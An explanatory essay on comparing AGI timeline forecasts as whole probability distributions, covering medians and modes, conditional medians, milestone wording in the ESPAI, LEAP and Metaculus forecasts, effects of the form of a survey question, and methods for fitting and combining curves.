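# How far apart AGI timeline forecasts are when whole probability distributions are compared

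## Why a median year says little about a timeline forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers, small research groups and members of public forecasting sites all forecast when it will arrive. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches some stated milestone. The forecaster divides 100% among the possible years, giving more to the likelier ones, and may reserve some for the possibility that AI never reaches the milestone.

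Newspapers report almost none of a forecast's probability distribution. People repeat a single year, usually the median, and use it to sort forecasters into a short-timelines camp and a long-timelines camp. To tell whether the camps are as far apart as those years suggest, we need to compare the whole distributions, which requires a little vocabulary.

### One forecast in full

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario in which AI development runs out of control. He also publishes his probability curves, which few forecasters do. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, reproduced Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. The curve forecasts when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord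 divided it by US presidential term, and his figures are enough to reconstruct its outline.

| Period | Share of probability | Running total | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 10 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 9 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 3 |
| January 2037 to about 2051 | 14% | 90% | about 1 |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% | |

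Ord gives the first three shares directly. He leaves 24% for everything after January 2037 and puts 10% of the total more than 25 years away, so 14% falls in between. The last column is each share divided by the length of its period.

That last column is a coarse version of the density, the curve people usually draw. The density's height at any year is the rate at which probability accumulates there. Its peak is the mode, the most likely year, which for Kokotajlo was 2028. The running total is the cumulative curve, which gives the probability that AI has reached the milestone by each date. It crosses 50% at the median year, 2030, and the years when it crosses other percentages are the other percentiles. Kokotajlo's curve crosses 10% in 2027 and 90% after 2050. The span between those two crossings is his 80% interval, so he gives a 20% chance to dates outside it.

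The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) is easy to confuse with the median year. Kokotajlo thought the milestone was more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any other single year, but he put only a 27% chance on it arriving by the end of 2028. His median was therefore later than 2028.

A "two-year timeline" usually can't refer to the mean, though that might well be most people's first guess. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short explanatory note, points out that an average needs a year for every outcome, and "never" has no year. Even a 1% chance of "never" makes the mean infinite or undefined, unless the forecaster leaves those cases out and averages over the rest. The non-arrival probability is the share that falls on "never" or after the last date a survey asks about. A forecast still has a median year as long as this probability is below 50%. The 90th percentile requires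 it to be below 10%, so a forecaster with 15% on "never" has an 80% interval with no upper end.

Most published curves look like Kokotajlo's, with an early peak and a long right tail. Part of the reason is that a forecast can't assign probability to years that have already passed, but has no latest possible year. Forecasters also tend to be unsure of the remaining time by a multiple, not by a fixed number of years. Suppose someone gives equal chances to 2, 4, 8 and 16 more years of work. Half the probability then falls within four years and the other half is spread over the following twelve. Slowing growth lengthens the tail further. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project pointed out that growth in computing power and human research labour gets slower the further out one projects, so the same amount of progress takes more calendar time and the uncertainty spreads over more years.

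The length of the tail can differ by decades between people who otherwise agree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives percentiles for a milestone that comes before AGI, the "Automated Coder", which is an AI good enough at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The three forecasters work together, use the same model and assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was January 2027, his median November 2027 and his 90th percentile April 2030, so his 10th percentile was ten months before the median and his 90th was 29 months after it. Halstead had the same 10th percentile, but a median of January 2029 and a 90th percentile of January 2050. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90th percentile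 October 2070.

Halstead's and Lifland's medians are only one year apart, but their 90th percentiles are almost 21 years apart, which readers can't infer from the medians alone.

### The medians that people quote

The years in circulation do look like the positions of rival camps.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Early 2026 | 2030 |
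| Metaculus forecasters | A "general AI system" that passes a four-part test, robotics included | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | March 2026 | 2038 |
| LEAP expert panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, given arrival before 2100 |

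Twenty years separate the first row from the last, and one could easily make the spread wider. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writing in early 2025 that something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. At the far end, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. (The milestones in the table differ as well, which accounts for some unknown part of the gap.)

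These numbers also become outdated quickly. The Metaculus figure, from the forecasting site's own question list, is a little earlier than the one 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports for February 2026, when forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020, the site's median was 50 years away. Ord was still giving 2038 in July.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved the most. His group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its medians for the top-expert milestone about a year and a half earlier. On 5 November, the research group METR estimated, in a report based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic, that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming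 no substantial deliberate slowdown. Any of them who put the chance above 50% now has a median no later than 2027.

It is unclear how much weight that shift deserves. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders mostly cannot check it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the shift but thinks some people have overdone it. Lifland and his co-authors now think an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027; Mowshowitz puts the probability of that somewhat under 50%. The Metaculus and LEAP figures in the table predate the METR report, as does Ord's.

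The 2050 in the LEAP row applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. It comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the June 2026 report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's median probability that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and its unconditional median is some way past 2050. This calculation is approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Comparing 2050 with 2030 without noting the condition makes the experts seem to expect AGI sooner than they do.

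### Different parts of one curve, or different curves

Ord argues in his essay that the debate between short and long timelines is largely the wrong debate, and that most people should have broad timelines instead. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. His reasons are that smart, informed people disagree too much for anyone to be entitled to a narrow range, and that many of them, including Kokotajlo, already hold broad distributions.

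Ord argues that no single number sums up a curve of this shape, so people pick whichever part suits their purpose, and much of the apparent dispute comes from their describing "different parts of the same elephant". Those who worry about catastrophe, and those who are selling AI, talk about the next few years. Most of them mean that transformation in that window has a decent chance and would matter enormously, not that it is more likely than not. More cautious people reply that ten or twenty years is likelier than just a few. Both claims can be true at once, and Ord says they are on his own distribution.

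Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to illustrate what a median leaves out. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's median was four years away, which a listener will take to mean something like three to five years. That window lies wholly inside the presidential term that starts in January 2029, and Kokotajlo gave that entire term only 35%, so he thought AGI would probably not arrive within the window. Ord imagines a policymaker who studies the full curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea, since AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range. Ord thinks this summary slightly undersells the curve but is better than "four years", and that it would also do for his own forecast.

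*AI 2027* is one documented case of the confusion Ord describes. He says the scenario got its name because Kokotajlo's median had once been 2027. By the time it came out, 2027 was only his mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* told readers that his median had already slipped to 2028, and that the team had kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reported that an expert had changed his mind and moved his forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says his AGI median went from 2028 to 2030 over the same period. He had changed his mind by about two years, but some of the rest of the reported shift came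 from comparing an old mode with newer central estimates.

An event can come later than a forecast's median year without the forecast being wrong. Mowshowitz points out in *AI #194* that half of all events will come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median, but he expects critics to declare the 2027 forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly.

People do quote different parts of the curve, and Ord says this explains "a substantial amount" of the total disagreement, though he offers no measurement. His main evidence is a chart of three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The three curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and the shaded areas largely overlap despite very different medians.

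Stretching a curve, though, changes the probability of arrival by almost every date, often most in the early years. Ord, for example, gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, meaning by about March 2031. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, was above 50% by that date. Their probabilities for the same date therefore differ by at least 30 percentage points. Ord's milestone is probably more demanding, which would explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

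Two broad distributions can agree about most of the century and still disagree sharply about the next five years. A government deciding whether to have an emergency plan ready by 2031 would therefore get quite different advice from the two men, however much their curves overlap. Asking how far apart the forecasts are can mean asking how much the distributions overlap or how much they differ on given dates, and a good answer to one question may be a poor answer to the other.

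## Putting the forecasts on the same question

Kokotajlo's 2030 and the LEAP panel's 2050 are answers to different questions, so the twenty years between them can't all count as disagreement. Two forecasts are comparable when they concern the same milestone, rest on the same assumptions, date from about the same time and treat the possibility that the milestone is never reached in the same way. The medians in the table above come from forecasts that differ in all four respects.

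The milestone causes the most trouble, because a change of wording that looks harmless can move the answer by decades.

### Every task, or every occupation

The two academic medians mentioned earlier, 2047 and 2116, come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues answered. The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work where being human is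 itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 and the second group's in 2116. Other editions show the same pattern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the newest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

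| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two forecasts has shrunk but is still very large, and full automation of labour is still forecast to come later, when it should come first or at about the same time. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation. Each person answered only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers can't both represent what AI researchers think about a single event.

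The gap between the task and occupation forecasts appears in the raw survey answers, so curve fitting didn't create it either. Adamczewski (2024) examined those answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

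Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause of the gap. One possible cause is that only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. If researchers expect wars or collapses, the occupations forecast would be later. In the raw answers, the average chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. As a rough test, suppose the two milestones are the same event and the condition explains the whole difference. The chance of avoiding disruption could then be at most 12.3 divided by 34.7, or about 35%. The average AI researcher would have to put at least 65% on a major disruption to science within two decades, which is hard to believe. The condition probably explains some of the gap, but far from all of it.

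The other candidates are about how people read the question. Before forecasting full automation, the occupations group had to forecast four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Having just pictured a stubborn case, they may have answered more cautiously. They may also have thought more about physical work, or slipped into forecasting when employers would actually replace people. That last misreading is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe the occupations estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the question expressly ruled out. (Language models did most of the drafting, and RAND's researchers did the fact-checking.)

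Adamczewski found that the tasks result had been reported far more widely than the occupations result, so readers rarely see both. He would rather publish one combined figure and gets a median of 2073, though he also combines individual answers differently from Grace and colleagues. A single figure stops people from choosing the version they like, but it is a compromise between two groups who seem to have pictured different things.

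Even when the milestone is worded identically, forecasts depend on whether people are asked for years or for probabilities. Half of the ESPAI respondents gave years for set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the tasks milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally, and the well-known 2047 forecast combines the two. A person who states a median year and a person who states a probability for 2035 may therefore seem to disagree partly because they were asked in different ways.

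Sarma and colleagues judge that definitions explain some of the disagreement over AGI, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The three AI Futures forecasters, who share a model and a definition, are an example.

### What LEAP's 2050 depends on

The panel's AGI question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available system. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same report instead describes the milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on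 the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. The footnote's milestone is harder than the one in the main text because top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

Milestones are easiest to compare when one implies the other. ESPAI's "every task" more or less implies LEAP's AGI, because LEAP's definition excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and allows a higher cost. A consistent forecaster should therefore expect LEAP's milestone first. Kokotajlo's milestone also requires more skill than LEAP's, because it sets the bar at top human experts. Adjusting for this difference in skill would widen the gap between his forecast and the panel's, although adjusting for LEAP's cost limit would narrow it.

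The Metaculus forecast is harder to put on the same question. According to the copy of its criteria on the Longterm Wiki, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions, and a single demonstration is enough. LEAP requires no robotics, but it requires a product that works across every desk job at a tolerable price. Either could come first, so a forecast of one can't be converted arithmetically into a forecast of the other.

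The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, the median forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

| By | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
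| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's overall median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. That happens when the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The middle column reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the median at about 2057. A curve would move it by about a year. This median is comparable with Kokotajlo's. Since 20% of the probability is left over, the panel's 80% interval has no upper end before 2100.

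Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. This implies an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

The same adjustment hardly affects Kokotajlo's forecast. He put 10% on dates after about 2051, including "never". If we drop all of that and rescale the rest, his new median is the point where his original curve reached 45%. The curve was rising by about nine points a year there, so the median moves about half a year earlier. LEAP's curve rises by less than two points a year, so the same kind of correction moves its median by seven years. The two medians are about 27 years apart if we count non-arrival in both forecasts, and about 20 if we exclude it from both. Either figure is defensible if one states the basis. The usual comparison of 2030 with 2050 takes one number from each basis, and it is close to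 the second figure only because Kokotajlo's non-arrival probability is so small.

LEAP's 2057 is only approximate, since it combines two medians that may come from different people. For example, one of three panelists might give an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 30% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, which makes 24% overall. The second might give 60% and 50%, or 30% overall, and the third 95% and 90%, or about 86% overall. The median answers to the two questions are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median overall forecast is 30%. Other sets of answers would make the product too low. Multiplying the medians is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that those surest AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That seems roughly plausible for AGI, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

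LEAP's condition, that the milestone arrives before 2100, is unusually easy to remove because the milestone has no chance of arriving by then if the condition fails. With most other conditions, the milestone could still arrive if the condition failed. Lifland and his co-authors gave AI a 35–65% chance of outdoing top experts before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Removing that assumption requires the probability of a slowdown and the probability that the milestone arrives in time despite one. Suppose someone gives the milestone a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 70% of 50% plus 30% of 10%, or 38%. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore give different dates because they disagree about politics, or because only one of them included politics in the forecast.

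### What will happen, and what a panel will say

On LEAP's AGI question, panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the probability that AGI will exist.

An earlier LEAP question shows how much this can matter. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. Its report presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointing out that predicting a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

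In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 23% of 90% plus 77% of 20%, or about 36%.

The institute had instead asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid". Suppose a forecaster expects 49 out of 57 panelists to choose it if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two numbers, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. That comes to about 21 panelists, or 37%. (titotal gives 20 panelists and 35%, apparently from a slightly different starting number.) If LEAP had scored by absolute error, her best answer would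 have been the number for the likelier case. Few people filling in a long survey will work this out, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

The institute accepted the criticism of its wording, and by 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, mainly on the good grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so researchers can check who forecast well. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the group helps separate a stubborn panelist's own view from the verdict they expect from the others. titotal replied that one number can't do that, since 50% could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance or from someone who thinks the panel votes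 at random. titotal would ask for the plain probability first and then add the questions that can be scored, which seems right, at least for readers who mainly want to know what experts believe. Karger also objected that the error had no large effect on the report's findings, and titotal agreed that it doesn't undermine the rest of the report.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this because its answer is a probability, not a share of votes. People could still fail to agree that AGI exists when it does, or agree that it exists when it doesn't, but over a whole century this probably makes little difference to the total. Someone who thinks AGI has an 85% chance of existing before 2100, a 95% chance of being recognized if it does, and a 10% chance of being declared by mistake if it doesn't should answer 82%.

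The dates are more sensitive. Panelists may argue for years about whether a system beats strong professionals in every desk job. They already disagree about the present. Bouchard thought LEAP's slow scenario for 2030 was close to AGI, while one of the report's authors replied that some people considered it already achieved. If agreement came three years after the fact, the panel's 2050 would correspond to AGI in 2047. That would add only about five percentage points to its probability of AGI by 2050. Kokotajlo's curve rises much faster around its median, so a three-year delay would change his probability for a date near the median by more than 25 points. An agreement clause therefore makes little difference in a long-timelines forecast, but in a short-timelines one it could invalidate the comparison.

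### When people gave their answers

AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, so its 2042 median for tasks should be compared with other forecasts from late 2024. Comparing it with forecasts from 2026 would mix disagreement between forecasters with the effect of almost two years of news. The same median moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 editions.

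The facts can even change while a survey is open. LEAP's panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists who answered after that could have known that most of the year's expected progress had already happened.

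We can correct an old forecast for the passage of time by removing the probability on dates that have gone by and rescaling the rest, but we can't know how the news would have changed it. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve put 28% on the milestone arriving before January 2029 and 35% on the following four years. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, 72% remains. Since 35 is just under half of 72, his median would move from 2030 to shortly after January 2033, even if he hadn't changed his mind about anything. This correction always makes a forecast later, while in recent years the news has mostly made forecasts earlier, so correcting an old survey only for the passage of time may move it further from what the respondents now believe.

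Differences in the milestone or the form of the question usually can't be corrected numerically. At most, one can say whether a mismatch makes the date earlier or later, and sometimes even that is unclear. For example, LEAP's overall median of 2057 falls between ESPAI's 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Depending on which ESPAI wording is used, AI researchers appear to have either much shorter or much longer timelines than the LEAP panel.

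### A checklist

| Check | Signs that a comparison has failed |
|---|---|
| Same milestone | It says only "AGI", or the harder milestone has the earlier date and nobody explains why. |
| Same condition | The question contains "if", "given" or "assuming", and the headline doesn't. |
| Same date of forecast | It gives only publication dates, or sets an old survey against a forecast revised last month. |
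| Same treatment of non-arrival | It sets a median "given arrival" beside an ordinary median, or one curve reaches 100% and the other stops at 80%. |
| Same kind of answer | It reports a share of votes as a probability, or compares years given for set probabilities with probabilities given for set years. |

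## Recovering a whole distribution from a few stated numbers

Most forecasters state only two or three points of their distribution. Respondents to the ESPAI survey, for example, entered three numbers and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curve that the researchers later fitted to those numbers. The analyst has to fill in everything between the stated numbers and beyond the last one, and how they do this can make two forecasts look closer together or further apart.

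Adamczewski thinks it may be better to compare raw answers without fitting a curve when everyone has answered the same question in the same form, because this avoids extra assumptions. But most comparisons need a probability for a date that forecasters weren't asked about. ESPAI asks for the chance of a milestone within 10 years, which meant by 2033 in the 2023 edition and by 2032 in the 2022 edition, so even comparing these two editions requires fitting a curve.

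### From three points to a curve

The analyst first writes each answer as a pair, a number of years from now and the probability of arrival by then. Some answers need cleaning. Grace and colleagues found 196 people whose probabilities fell as the years went on, and removed those answers because a cumulative probability can't fall. Some people typed a calendar year instead of a number of years. Others typed "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years.

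Next the analyst picks a family of curves, meaning a formula with a few adjustable numbers. Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, which has two: one sets the curve's shape and the other stretches it along the time axis. Its right tail thins out fairly quickly. The lognormal distribution, which also has two, is an ordinary bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the waiting time. It suits people who are unsure of the wait by a multiple, and its tail is longer. If m is the median wait and σ the spread, the probability of arrival within t years is

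F(t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. Both families eventually reach 100%. If the forecaster thinks AI may never reach the milestone, the analyst multiplies the whole curve by 1 − q, where q is the probability of "never", and it then levels off below 100%.

A computer searches for the values of the curve's adjustable parameters that minimize a loss function, which measures how far the curve is from the stated points. A common loss function is the sum of the squared gaps between stated and fitted probabilities. The last step is to check whether the fitted curve still gives the forecaster's numbers at the stated dates. A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly, but it usually misses a third.

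### Three curves through the same numbers

The LEAP panel's overall forecast, worked out in the previous section, was 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which are 13, 24 and 39 years after 2026. I fitted a lognormal and a gamma curve to these points by least squares. The lognormal has a median wait of 30.5 years and a log standard deviation of 1.0. The gamma has a shape of 1.43 and a scale of 27.7 years. Both come within about half a percentage point of all three percentages, so these points are not enough to choose between them.

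The lognormal results can be worked out on a calculator. For 2035, nine years out, ln(9/30.5) is −1.22, and 11% of a standard bell curve lies below that value. The curve's 90th percentile is 1.28, so the 90% date is 30.5 × e^1.28, or about 110 years away, in 2136. The gamma results need a spreadsheet. The last row of the table treats the 20% probability that the panel placed after 2100 as "never" and fits a gamma curve to the remaining 80%.

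| Curve | By 2035 | By 2100 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 13% | 86% | about 2110 |
| Lognormal | 11% | 81% | about 2136 |
| Gamma with 20% on "never" | 12% | 76% | none |

All three curves have a median of about 2057, and their probabilities for 2035 are within two percentage points of each other. The 90th percentiles of the first two curves differ by 26 years, and the third curve has no 90th percentile.

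The gamma and lognormal fits did not use the panel's stated 80% chance of arrival by 2100. The lognormal curve comes within about one percentage point of that figure, while the plain gamma curve is six points too high. The lognormal's close match may be partly luck, because the panel's overall figures are approximate. Still, one extra survey question asking for the probability of arrival by a distant date constrains the tail more than any argument about which distribution family is right.

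### The choices that moved the survey's result

Adamczewski refitted the 2023 ESPAI answers, changing the loss function, the family of curves and the method of combining people's forecasts.

The loss function badly distorts some individual curves. Squared error penalizes a five-point miss equally at 99% and at 50%, although it is a much bigger change of opinion near 99%. So when a gamma curve can't fit all three points, it tends to match two and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of about 7,000 to 1.

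Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it adds up

−[ p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) ]

over the three points. The penalty becomes very large when the curve is nearly certain and the forecaster wasn't. On his informal reading, squared error gives extremely poor fits to more than 15% of the answers. Yet the combined curve for all respondents hardly changed when he switched.

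Changing the distribution family made barely more difference to the combined forecast. He tried the Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, and also "flexible" curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly. The mathematics behind the flexible curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. He says he doesn't fully understand why the choice mattered so little, and suggests that most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with. The result is more reassuring for a survey of hundreds of people than for a comparison of two named forecasters, where a bad fit isn't averaged with many others.

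The method of combining individual forecasts mattered most. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year, and in every case he plotted, the median curve starts below the average and later overtakes it, so it represents a narrower distribution. On the question about automating every occupation, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near zero and another near 100%. Most respondents are nearly certain that automation will be feasible by 2500, which puts the median for that year close to 100%, but a sizeable minority gives lower probabilities that pull the average down.

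With averaging, the combined forecasts reach 80% in 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations. Adamczewski's preferred version pools the two questions with equal weight, takes the median and reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either. Pooling alone can't explain the earlier date, since averaging the two groups' probabilities would give a date between 2110 and 2843. Almost all of the shift must come from using the median instead of the average. But he rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it mainly for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities for each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years for each probability.

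The alternatives to averaging probabilities are worse. Averaging years fails because some people answered "never". On the tasks question, the average answer for the 90% date was 457,000 years away, while the median was 50 years. About 850 people answered in that form, so just four entries of 100 million years could produce that average. The geometric mean of the odds gives extreme answers more weight than the ordinary average does. It combines 10% and 1% into about 3.2%, and 10% and 0.1% into about 1.0%, whereas the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and for nearly every year some of the fitted ESPAI curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

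### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The form of the question affects ESPAI's answers much more than the choice of curve family does. The 50% point for the tasks milestone was 34 years away for people who gave probabilities and 17 years away for people who gave years. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two forms at random, so the form of the question must explain nearly all of the difference.

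The raw answers show the same doubling. Among people who gave years, the median answer was 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40 years.

The probability at 20 years was 50% among people who gave years and 30% among people who gave probabilities, an effect of 20 percentage points. At 10 years the effect is about 13 points, using linear interpolation between the answers of the people who gave years.

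The effect also appears in questions about things other than human-level AI, such as the automation of retail sales jobs. The median person who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on those jobs being automated by 2043, but only about 15% of the people who gave years put their 50% point in 2043 or later.

A 2024 survey on whether AI systems will ever have subjective experience, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), also asked for both years and probabilities. When AI researchers gave years, their median for a 50% chance was 2050. When they gave probabilities, their medians were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. A straight line between those reaches 50% at about 2071, which again makes the wait nearly twice as long. At the 10% level the effect disappears or even reverses, since the median year given was 2030 and the probabilities imply about 2028. Two interpolated points are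 weak evidence, but they suggest that the doubling holds better in the middle of the curve than at its start.

This gives a rough noise floor of a factor of two in the remaining time. If two groups answered in different forms, or if nobody knows which form they used, a smaller gap can't count as disagreement. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was nearly five years away. The Metaculus median in July was a little over six years away, so the gap is well below the noise floor even before allowing for the different milestones. Ord's 2038 was about twelve years away, two and a half times as far as Kokotajlo's, which is a little above the floor. The LEAP panel's overall median was about six times as far away as Kokotajlo's, a gap too large for any effect of the size seen in these surveys to produce.

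The floor doesn't apply when both sides answered the same form of the question, because the form then shifts both sets of answers in the same direction. ESPAI's tasks median moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Although this is less than the 17-year effect of the question's form, it is evidence that opinion had changed, because both editions mixed the two forms.

Careful forecasters may also be less sensitive to the form of the question than survey respondents. In January 2023, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave both their probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 and the years by which they put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%. They defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test. Each person's answers fit on a single rising curve. For example, one forecaster gave exactly 50% to AGI by 2050 and also named 2050 as the 50% year.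 This suggests that asking the same person in both forms would remove much of the effect of the question's form. It doesn't prove that the forecasters' first instincts agreed, because people who answer both ways can notice a clash and fix it.

### Why the right tail is the least reliable part

The eight forecasters' 10% dates all fell between 2025 and 2028, and their medians between 2034 and 2060. Six of them put their 90% dates between 2075 and 2250. The other two never reached 90%, because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving.

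Samotsvety's published average for the year by which AGI is 90% likely is 2164, but it covers only the six forecasters who gave a year. If the two who gave none are counted as the latest answers, the median 90% date is between 2200 and 2250. Fitting a gamma curve to each forecaster's answers and combining the curves gives a 90% date of 2104. The same procedure moves the group's 50% date by only two years, from 2041 to 2043.

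Part of the instability depends on how steeply the curve rises. Changing a probability by one percentage point would move Kokotajlo's early-2026 median by about six weeks. Far out in the tail, where cumulative probability may rise by less than one point a year, the same change can move a percentile by years.

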